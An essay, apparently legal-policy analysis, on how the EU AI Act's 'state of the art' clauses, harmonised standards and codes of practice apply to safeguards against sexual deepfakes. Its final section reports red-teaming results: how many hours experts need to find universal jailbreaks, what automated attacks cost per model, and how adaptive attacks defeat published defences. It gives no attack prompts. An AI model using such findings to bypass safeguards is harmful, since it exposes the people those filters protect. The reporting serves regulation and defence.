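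The ruling is narrower than its most famous lines. Hand found no general custom about radios, since some tugs had them and others did not, so he did not have to overrule a practice that everyone followed. Radios were also already on sale. The case therefore gives a court much more support for requiring a provider to install a better filter already in use elsewhere than for requiring one that nobody has built.

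Fifteen years later, Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat with their pumps, but the attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and left the owner to bear a third of the losses from the sinking. The owner's duty depends on three quantities: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the injury if it happens (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Someone who omits a precaution is liable if

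B < PL

Suppose an online image editor handles 50 million requests a year, and its existing safeguards let through one forbidden picture per 100,000 requests, or 500 a year. If a court values the harm of each picture at €20,000, the expected harm (PL) is 20 cents per request, or €10 million a year.

The provider could add a second output filter that catches 80 per cent of these pictures. Computing costs 2 cents per request, or €1 million a year. The filter also wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of requests, or 250,000 a year. If each wrongful refusal costs the provider and its users €4, that adds another €1 million, bringing the burden to €2 million a year. Because the filter does not remove the whole risk, the court should compare this burden with the harm that the filter prevents.

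| Precaution | Pictures prevented each year | Harm prevented | Burden | Required by the formula? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Second filter | 400 | €8 million | €2 million | Yes |
| Third filter, equally effective against the remaining pictures | 80 | €1.6 million | €2 million | No |
| No photographs of people, instead of extra filters | 450 | €9 million | €30 million | No |

The result depends heavily on the price assigned to the harm, which makes the calculation less objective than it looks. At €30,000 per picture, the third filter prevents €2.4 million of harm and becomes mandatory. Refusing to accept photographs of people also becomes mandatory above about €67,000 per picture. No market sets a price for being the subject of a sexual deepfake, and many people would object to weighing that harm against a company's revenue at all.

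Attackers can also change what the formula requires. If someone publishes a jailbreak that cuts the second filter's success rate from 80 to 10 per cent, the filter still costs €2 million but prevents only €1 million of harm. The formula no longer requires it, even though 90 per cent of the pictures it is meant to stop now get through. A court would have to look for other precautions, such as blocking the published jailbreak, which might cost very little.

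European safety law often uses a stricter comparison known as ALARP, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Teichmann reads the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems this way in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*. On that reading, the provider must keep reducing the risk until the cost of any further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefits. In the example, the third filter costs €2 million and prevents €1.6 million of harm. That is hardly a gross disproportion, so the provider would probably have to install it.

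### The versions in the AI Act

Under Article 8, high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The phrase mixes two of the levels in the Kalkar decision, since general recognition defines the lowest level and the state of the art is not supposed to require it. If "generally acknowledged" means that most companies have adopted a measure, the industry can keep its own duty low by delaying adoption. A better reading is that experts generally acknowledge that the measure works. By 1928, for example, few people can have doubted that a radio could receive a weather report, even though only one company equipped its tugs with radios.

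Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate those models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. Here the phrase governs how providers look for weaknesses, not how strong the safeguards must be. The article omits the words "general acknowledgement", but "standardised" has a similar effect, because a testing method developed last month is unlikely to be standardised yet.

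The most detailed version is in Article 50(2), which requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect their artificial origin, for example with an invisible watermark. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take account of the limits of each type of content, the costs, and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the grace period for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 ended on 2 December.

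The European Commission explained "technically feasible" in draft guidelines in May 2026 and has since issued a final version. According to a summary of the draft by the law firm Covington (2026), a solution is feasible if providers can implement it with currently available technology in the system's particular architecture and operating environment. Feasibility does not depend on an individual provider's resources, so a small company cannot call a method infeasible merely because the company finds it expensive.

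The draft also shows that a state-of-the-art clause can require more than any single product offers. The Commission found that no marking technique was effective, interoperable, robust and reliable all at once, and concluded that providers currently had to combine several. One technique could be enough in a few low-risk settings, such as a vehicle's navigation system. By the same logic, an image generator's provider could not defend a weak filter just by showing that every other filter was also weak, but would also have to show that combining them did not help.

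Schmitz similarly separates cost from the state of the art. The state of the art is objective and consists of the most effective methods available on the market, whatever a given company can afford. Cost comes in afterwards, through words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate". The practical advantage of this order is that a company using a cheaper method has to admit that a better one exists and explain why it did not use it.

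Article 50(2) binds providers only "as far as this is technically feasible". The ban has no such wording and requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the forbidden material. A prosecutor could argue that legislators omitted it deliberately and that the ban, like the licensing rule for reactors, is not limited by what engineers can achieve. The provider would answer that "reasonable and adequate" already contains that limit.

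### A defence for defects that nobody could discover

Product liability law uses scientific knowledge for the opposite purpose, to excuse a manufacturer. Manufacturers in the EU must compensate people injured by defective products even if they were not careless. However, the 1985 Product Liability Directive contained what lawyers call the development-risk defence. As Schmitz summarises it, a manufacturer could escape liability by proving that, when it put the product into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect.

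The 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It keeps the defence but changes the relevant period. Article 11 refers to the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" when the product went on the market or while it was within the manufacturer's control. A company that can still update its software may have that control. The provider of a hosted model therefore can't rely only on what scientists knew at launch if someone discovered the defect a year later while the provider was still running the model.

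The defence protects a manufacturer from liability for defects that nobody could discover, but not for known defects that nobody can fix. A provider might be able to use it if a model had a dangerous ability that no existing test could reveal. The defence would not be available if the model's safeguards could be bypassed with a familiar kind of jailbreak, even if every expert agreed that no complete fix existed. Since researchers have repeatedly shown that safeguards can fail, the defence will probably be of little use against claims about ordinary jailbreaks.

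### Three weaknesses of the clause

Hand's opinion and the Kalkar decision both prevent an industry from setting its own standard of care, but in practice the industry itself often has to collect any evidence that it is behind. Germany's federal office for information security (BSI) says that the state of the art cannot be described in general and conclusive terms. Operators of critical infrastructure or their associations may therefore write security standards for their own sector and submit them to the office for review. Schmitz warns that associations want approval for whatever they already regard as best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art, and that their criteria are not always transparent.

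Other groups have the opposite interest. *State of the art* (Bartels, Barth and colleagues, 2023), a guide published by the German IT security association TeleTrusT, describes a standardised method for grading each measure, with published results and public discussion. Its listed contributors include employees of CrowdStrike and Hornetsecurity, which sell security products. Sellers gain when the law expects more protection, but operators have to pay for it. A court can learn from both but should know who is paying the experts. Large AI providers often build their own safeguards, so on this question their interests are closer to those of the operators.

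Formal standards can also lag behind the state of the art. Under Recital 121 of the EU AI Act, harmonised standards are "normally expected to reflect the state of the art", and the word "normally" allows for a standard that no longer reflects it.

A more awkward problem arises when the best safeguard is secret or belongs to one company. The definition Schmitz uses refers to methods available in trade, and a tool may not count as available if its only vendor offers it to competitors on abusive terms. That protects smaller providers from having to buy from a rival at any price. But if a leading company develops an excellent filter and keeps it to itself, the filter may never become part of the state of the art, leaving victims of every other service less protected. Companies also have a good reason to keep filters secret, because attackers can use a detailed description of a filter to look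 for gaps.

An authority does not always need to know how a secret filter works. If one image editor passes a test that its competitors fail, the result is evidence that better protection is possible, and the authority can ask the competitors why they have not achieved it. They may have a good answer, such as a lack of the data or computing power that the leading company used. The filter's owner does not have that excuse, and because what is reasonable under recital 12 depends on the specific system, an authority could expect the owner to use its own filter even if nobody else can buy it.

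The third weakness, that the best available measure may still be poor, is the most serious for AI. Teichmann offers two replies, which are in tension. The first is that Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce the residual risk to a level that can be judged acceptable, and the system should not go into use if state-of-the-art measures can't achieve this. But Teichmann also allows that where nobody knows how to remove a remaining risk, such as a very rare fault in a system that balances an electricity grid, the provider might argue that the risk is acceptable until a solution appears.

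The seriousness of the harm can reconcile the two. In the Kalkar decision, the tolerable probability fell as the possible damage grew, so a minor or very rare fault might be acceptable while a frequent and grave one was not. Sexual images of children made with a common image editor are a grave harm, which strengthens the case for making a provider give up features that filters cannot make safe. But Article 9 covers high-risk systems and does not govern the ban, so the argument there has to rest on the words "adequate" and "reliably prevent".

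Teichmann also expects acceptable residual risk to shrink over time, because better techniques make it reasonable to demand more. This is plausible for problems like bias in a hiring system, where nobody is trying to make the system more biased. But with jailbreaks, attackers improve their methods too. A provider could install the best filter of 2027 and still stop fewer forbidden pictures than it did with the best filter of 2026. Its measures would then have kept up with the state of the art even though the risk had grown.

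The state of the art does not determine how much risk is too much, so someone must decide. The Federal Constitutional Court left that decision for reactors to the executive, which examined each plant before it could operate. The AI Act has no licensing authority for image generators, so the provider makes the first judgement. For high-risk systems, the Act sets no numerical limits for harms to fundamental rights. Teichmann expects standards bodies and regulators to work out measures and acceptable levels over time.

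## How harmonised standards and codes of practice fill in the law

For high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, much of this work falls to two private associations in Brussels, CEN and CENELEC. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Since 1985 the EU has limited many of its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards, as the European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026. For instance, legislators might require that a toy not choke a child, and engineers then work out how large its detachable parts must be. The standards for high-risk AI are more than a year late. There are no standards for the ban on sexual deepfake generators, so providers must rely on other documents.

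### The life of a harmonised standard

The Commission starts the process with a formal request that lists the legal requirements the standard must cover and sets a delivery date. National governments have to approve the request. For the AI Act, this stage took a year, from a first draft on 20 May 2022 to adoption on 22 May 2023. CEN and CENELEC may refuse a request, but according to the Future of Life Institute they usually accept, even if they doubt they can meet the date.

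Experts appointed by the national bodies then write the text in a technical committee. For AI, this is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which began work in June 2021, almost two years before the formal request. CEN and CENELEC do not pay these experts. A draft can move on only if the experts reach a consensus, meaning that no important group still opposes it on a point of substance. Drafting usually takes a year or more.

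The public enquiry comes next and normally lasts twelve weeks. National bodies collect comments in their countries, send them to the committee and vote on the draft. The comments often conflict, and the experts may settle an argument by leaving out the disputed passage. This improves the draft's chance of passing, but the finished standard may no longer cover everything the Commission requested. In a standard on AI safeguards, the passage most likely to be left out is probably the one that specifies how strong a safeguard must be, since it would cost some companies the most.

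After revising the draft, the committee submits it to a formal vote of the national bodies, which takes about eight weeks. CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard and usually sell it. A European standard typically takes around three years from the start of drafting to publication.

A harmonised standard takes effect under the AI Act only after the Commission checks that it meets the Commission's request and the law, then cites its reference number in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can rebut the presumption by showing what is wrong with the system. A provider that doesn't follow the standard can comply in another way, but it must prove that its way is good enough.

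Applying harmonised standards also lets makers of certain products, such as toys, assess those products themselves under EU law. Under the AI Act as amended in 2026, a manufacturer whose product is also a high-risk AI system keeps this option only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications written by the Commission, for all the Act's technical requirements. Otherwise, it has to pay an outside body to assess the product.

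A member state or the European Parliament can object to a cited standard that does not fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. CEN and CENELEC also review each standard at least every five years, and a substantial revision goes through enquiry, voting and citation again. This pace suits toys, because the ways children swallow them change little over time, but a list of known jailbreaks would be badly out of date by its first review.

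### Why the AI Act's standards are late

In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025, but they missed that date. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final text of the Act and moved the deadline to 31 August, which they also missed. Missing a deadline has no automatic consequence, and the request remains in force.

Part of the delay comes from the subject matter. Food-safety experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million and let any competent laboratory check it. The Future of Life Institute considers similar numerical limits unlikely for high-risk AI, which ranges from exam marking to border control and has no long record of use to draw on. About a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with the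 standards' structure, scope and consistency with one another.

The committee could not simply adopt international standards either. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and found it unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management, partly because the two define risk differently. ISO management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Under the ISO definition, a company could manage the risk that a scandal would hurt its sales while doing little for the people its system had injured.

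In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. Small groups of experts could finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in the public enquiry could be published without a separate formal vote. This saves months but removes a stage at which national bodies could reject the final text.

The first resulting standard is EN 18286, which covers quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to control its own design, testing and record-keeping. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, a German data-protection blog post, dates the standard to the summer of 2026. On 19 October the Commission announced that it had published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. That was almost 41 months after the original request.

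The other main drafts cover risk management (prEN 18228), logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1), accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2), cybersecurity (prEN 18282), bias (prEN 18283) and dataset quality (prEN 18284). "prEN" marks a draft European standard. None appears to have reached the Official Journal by early December 2026, so a provider cannot yet rely on any of them for a presumption of conformity.

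Even the legal effect of EN 18286 is open to argument. Article 40(1) of the Act attaches the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, but the duty to have a quality management system, which EN 18286 covers, is in Section 3. A subparagraph added to Article 40(2) in 2026 refers to a presumption for both sections, which suggests that legislators assumed the presumption extended to Section 3. A court would probably agree, because the standard would otherwise have little legal purpose.

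Legislators responded to the delay in standards by postponing the duties. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission had argued that the lack of standards jeopardised the rules' "successful entry into application", because companies would not know what to do and authorities would not know what to check.

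The Commission originally proposed that the duties start a fixed period after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, or on the two later dates at the latest. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead. This gives companies more certainty and prevents a slow committee from delaying the law, but the same problem will return if important standards are still missing in December 2027.

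### What a standard could require against attackers

JTC 21's working drafts are confidential, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), but the law they have to turn into technical requirements is public. Under Article 15 of the AI Act, high-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The article lists several attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks.

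The Commission's request divides this subject between two standards. The robustness standard deals mainly with errors, faults and unexpected conditions, such as fog obscuring a camera's view. The cybersecurity standard deals with deliberate attacks, so most of the rules on adversarial inputs belong there. A provider would have to plan for attacks throughout the system's life, because Article 15 covers response as well as prevention.

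It is much harder to write a test for how well an AI system resists attack. When the Commission assesses a standard, it uses a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under that checklist, tests should be reproducible, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. These criteria are sensible for a product like a kettle, but the result of an attack on an AI system depends heavily on who is attacking, and one team may succeed in an afternoon after another has failed for a week.

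The drafters could list fixed attacks that any laboratory could repeat, but providers could train their systems against the list, and attackers would use other methods. They could instead require the provider to hire skilled testers, give them enough time and fix what they find. That requirement would stay useful for longer, but two honest laboratories might reach different results, and it would partly concern the company's competence. A standard could combine the two, with a fixed list as a minimum and open-ended testing on top. The Commission would still have to accept a less repeatable test than its checklist seems to favour.

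The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of connected products. Under a rule added in 2026, a high-risk AI system that is also covered by that act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it fulfils certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act.

None of this directly binds the provider of an ordinary image generator, which is usually not a high-risk system. A finished cybersecurity standard could still serve as evidence under the ban. If it described a workable way to test filters against jailbreaks, a provider that had never tried anything similar would find it harder to argue that its safeguards were adequate.

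### Why no standard covers the ban

Article 40's presumption of conformity covers the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. It does not cover the prohibitions in Article 5. If CEN and CENELEC wrote a standard on preventing sexual deepfakes, a provider that followed it could use it as evidence, but Article 40 would not require any authority to presume that the provider had complied with the ban.

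Common specifications would not fill this gap, because Article 41 covers the same two groups of duties as Article 40. Under Article 41, the Commission can write technical rules itself if, for example, the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something that neglects fundamental rights. It must also not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time. A provider that follows the specifications gets the same presumption, and one that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

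The Commission has not used its power to adopt common specifications, even for high-risk systems, although the missed deadlines met one of the conditions. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. It valued the consensus behind standards and preferred to fill the gap with guidance. There is also a practical argument against common specifications, since officials would need to find experts and complete within months work that JTC 21 had not finished in years.

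Only guidelines remain to fill in the details of the ban. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on subjects including prohibited practices, and to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. The four kinds of document differ as follows.

| Document | Author | Duties it can cover | Effect for a provider that follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard (Article 40) | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | High-risk systems and general-purpose models | Presumption of conformity, once cited |
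| Common specifications (Article 41) | Commission | High-risk systems and general-purpose models | Presumption of conformity |
| Code of practice (Article 56) | Experts and providers, with the Commission's AI Office | General-purpose models | A recognised way to show compliance, but no presumption |
| Guidelines (Article 96) | Commission | Many parts of the Act, including the Article 5 bans | No presumption, though authorities will probably follow them |

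Guidelines have an advantage in a fast-moving field because the Commission can update them on its own initiative, without waiting for 27 governments or a committee of volunteers. If a new attack made a common filter useless, the Commission could in principle publish new advice within weeks. However, guidelines give providers less certainty, because a court need not follow them.

One can defend the missing presumption on principle, because a presumption is easier to accept for the accuracy of recruitment software than for a system that produces sexual images of children. If a standard turned out to be weak, every provider that had followed it could rely on the presumption until the Commission withdrew the citation. But a company facing the Act's largest penalty has the least official help in working out how to avoid it. Legislators could have eased this problem by allowing a lower fine for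 companies that complied with a recognised test, without excusing the breach.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act gives providers of general-purpose models a faster substitute for harmonised standards, a code of practice. Independent experts began drafting it in September 2024, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. That was more than two months after the date set in the Act, but the process took less than ten months. CEN and CENELEC would normally need several times as long. The experts worked to their own timetable and did not need companies or countries to agree unanimously.

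The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the most advanced models, those with systemic risk. Its definition of the state of the art is stricter than the wording elsewhere in the Act. It defines best practice as the methods that providers of such models accept as the best, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Companies therefore cannot keep the standard low merely by agreeing that an older method is good enough. In the terms of the Kalkar decision, this standard is clearly above the generally recognised rules of technology and moves some way towards the latest science.

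Signatories' safeguards against jailbreaks and hostile retraining must suit the way they release the model. One option is to give access only to vetted users at first. A company that relies on a safeguard to call a risk acceptable must also test how far people can bypass or disable the safeguard and consider whether it is likely to become less effective, so testing it only against last year's attacks would not be enough.

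The code does not set a maximum jailbreak rate. Each signatory defines its own levels of acceptable risk, explains them to the AI Office, and must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model if the risk is too high. The system depends on the AI Office being able to tell when a level is too generous. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Sexual deepfakes are not on that list, although a signatory may have to add other risks that its model creates. A provider could therefore follow the chapter closely and still have weak protection against the outputs covered by the ban.

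Each company does some of the updating itself, since it must assess its safety framework at least once a year and send regular reports on its models. Under Article 56, the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate reviews of the code itself, especially as standards emerge, but the article sets no schedule for them.

Twenty-six companies were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety chapter. The Grok scandal followed a few months later, so signing that chapter did not guarantee good safeguards against such pictures.

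Companies that don't sign a code of practice have the same legal duties but must show by other means that they meet them. For signatories, the AI Office focuses on whether they keep their commitments under the code, and the Commission can take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. The original Article 56 also let the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by a formal act, but the 2026 amendments removed that power. The Commission now considers the opinion of a board of national representatives, assesses whether a code covers the relevant duties, and publishes the result.

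Interpreting the code can take a good deal of work. In October 2026 the European Commission published a study of a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It interprets the commitment by its wording, context and purpose, as a lawyer would interpret a statute, and ends with a checklist. This is useful for a compliance department, but it is not a simple way to fill in the law, since the study explains a code that itself explains an Act.

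The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. It can demand documents, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The first test came in the autumn, over incidents at AI companies (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies signed the code. Asking questions is the mildest of these powers, and how the Commission judges the answers will show more about how strictly it reads the code.

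The AI Office will also enforce the ban against many of the best-known chatbots. Since the 2026 amendments, it has been solely responsible for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for systems built into very large online platforms. The Commission therefore writes the guidelines on the ban and, through the AI Office, decides whether Grok's provider has broken it.

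### Private rule-making and the courts

Harmonised standards are formally voluntary, but they can determine what most companies do, so critics object that private associations are making law. *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, gives them some support. An Irish builder sued its supplier after the floors and ceilings of a Dublin youth centre cracked. The crushed rock under the building contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the European standard for such material. The Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal, so the Court can interpret it.

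The judgment also limits how far a standard protects a company. The Court held that the presumption under EU product law did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the rock was of merchantable quality under national sales law. The builder also did not have to use the standard's methods to prove that the rock was defective. An AI provider should likewise expect that, even if it had a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, a customer or victim could still bring a claim under another law and use evidence from outside the standard's tests.

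If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards on the safety of toys and on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment, finding an overriding public interest in access because citizens need to be able to know the law that affects them.

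Standards bodies earn part of their income by selling these documents, so the ruling threatens their funding. The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It argued to the Ombudsman that a standard has legal effects only after citation, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions remain outside the ruling. This is a fair reading of the judgment, which concerned finished standards, and it means that the public gains the right to read a standard only when the text is settled.

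Galvagna (2023) raises a deeper objection in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute: standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. An engineer can measure a recruitment system's error rate, but deciding how much worse the system may perform for one ethnic group than for another is a political judgement, even if it is written as a number in a technical document. The objection would also apply if CEN and CENELEC ever had to set a tolerable number of sexual deepfake victims.

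The Commission's main reply is that it checks the finished standards. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), sent to a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, the Commission disclaimed responsibility for the technical content but said that it could refuse to endorse a standard. A year later it emphasised its own role more. Seven of its officials were observers in JTC 21, five from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They could explain the law and warn of problems but could not vote or draft. The Commission can therefore stop a bad standard more easily than get a good one, and each missed deadline makes it harder to reject a mediocre draft.

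### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory also counted the committee's members. Of the 143 it identified, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent (Euronews, 2025). Civil society had 9 per cent. Microsoft and IBM each had four members. In response, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire run by the committee's inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half.

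These figures are less contradictory than they look. The Commission's majority combines several groups, and an "independent" expert may earn a living by advising companies. People who care about diversity may also have been more willing to answer a questionnaire on it. Outsiders cannot easily check the figures, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. Participants also promise not to reveal one another's affiliation without consent when they use information that is not in the official minutes.

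A headcount is a poor measure of influence because a large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for three years, while a charity may only be able to send someone to a few. The EU funds organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. The consumer organisation ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year on average and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000, but these sums cover standards on every subject, not just AI. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk and quality management.

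The Commission defends industry's role by pointing out that companies have the technical knowledge and will have to apply the standards. A committee of lawyers and campaigners would probably write tests that nobody could run. But companies have a direct interest in how demanding the tests are. Experts from the companies that build AI systems should take part, and the public should be able to find out who they are.

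Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, and she opened an inquiry in September 2025. The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and had meaningfully reviewed their work before approving it.

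She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and made suggestions, which she announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her remit. Naming the experts' employers would be a modest start, since it would not expose drafts or reduce sales of the finished standards.

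The Commission began a wider reform in the autumn of 2026, when it proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012. Adach (2026), writing for the open-source group OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, says the proposal's main elements include changes to common specifications and new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness. Adach also faults the old system for adapting slowly to fast-moving technologies, particularly software. Parliament and Council still have to agree on the text, so JTC 21 will probably finish many of its overdue drafts under the old rules.

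## How long AI safeguards hold

The EU ban requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" forbidden pictures, and the code of practice lets each company set its own level of acceptable risk. To judge a company under either text, an authority has to know how well safeguards resist people who try to defeat them. One measure researchers use is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a given test that obtain a forbidden output. Others are the hours an expert needs, or the money an automated attack costs, to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across most or all requests in a forbidden category.

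Most careful measurements of AI safeguards concern weapons and cyberattacks. There is much less evidence on sexual images, and a safeguard that works well for one category can be weak in another.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 advanced models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests. The Institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they attacked. The answers they obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

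For some systems, finding a jailbreak now takes much more effort. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. Its experts jailbroke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known method. The second took them more than seven hours and required a new method. But the comparison covers only two systems and one of the best-defended categories of misuse, so it mainly shows how well a company can protect a system when it makes the effort.

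Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, reports much more uneven results in *State of Jailbreaks*. One model's safeguards held for about five hours against requests for biological misuse but about 10 minutes against other harmful requests. Across companies, the newest models' safeguards lasted between 30 minutes and five hours.

This is partly because companies reserve their most expensive safeguards for a few categories. The UK AI Security Institute adds that a category with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, because a strict filter would block few legitimate requests. Generating nude images from photographs of real people is surely such a category. A provider whose filter can be bypassed in 10 minutes would therefore struggle to argue that a better one was impossible.

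The institute's 2026 results do not show the required time continuing to rise. Its testers needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

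The next model, GPT-5.6, had similar problems. According to the security company Penligent's summary of its system card (the safety document that a developer publishes with a model), the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

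Hours are a rough measure of how strong safeguards are. Seven hours on biology and six hours on cyberattacks are not directly comparable, and the testers also improve. Davies says the institute's team has come up with more sophisticated attacks every time defenders have made progress. A new model that takes as long to break as its predecessor may therefore have much better safeguards. Victims would still gain little from the improvement, because they face current attackers with current tools.

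### What an automated attack costs

FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, tested four leading models with software instead of experts so that each model faced the same attacks. The software sent them several hundred thousand prompts asking for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and with cyberattacks. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if the jailbreak succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It then calculated how much an attacker using the same software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

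The costs of breaking AI models' safeguards in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) differ by a factor of more than 200. Breaking xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58, or $24 for cyberattacks alone. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $278, according to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it estimates that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,000.

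These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The British institute's experts, for example, repeatedly broke GPT-5.6's safeguards before its release. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had responded to those particular attacks by the time it launched the model. But an estimate of $14,000 for one kind of attack is a poor guide to what a skilled team could do.

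FAR.AI also published a minimum standard based entirely on defences that other developers already use. The reasoning resembles Hand's in *The T. J. Hooper*, where other tugs on the route already had working radios. If a provider's model fails against attacks that its competitors' models withstand, the provider can hardly blame the limits of technology. A court could use such a comparison to decide whether safeguards match the state of the art, but the comparison would have to cover the kind of output in the case, and FAR.AI did not test sexual images.

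### Low failure rates and easy tests

A safeguard's low failure rate may only mean that the test was easy. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

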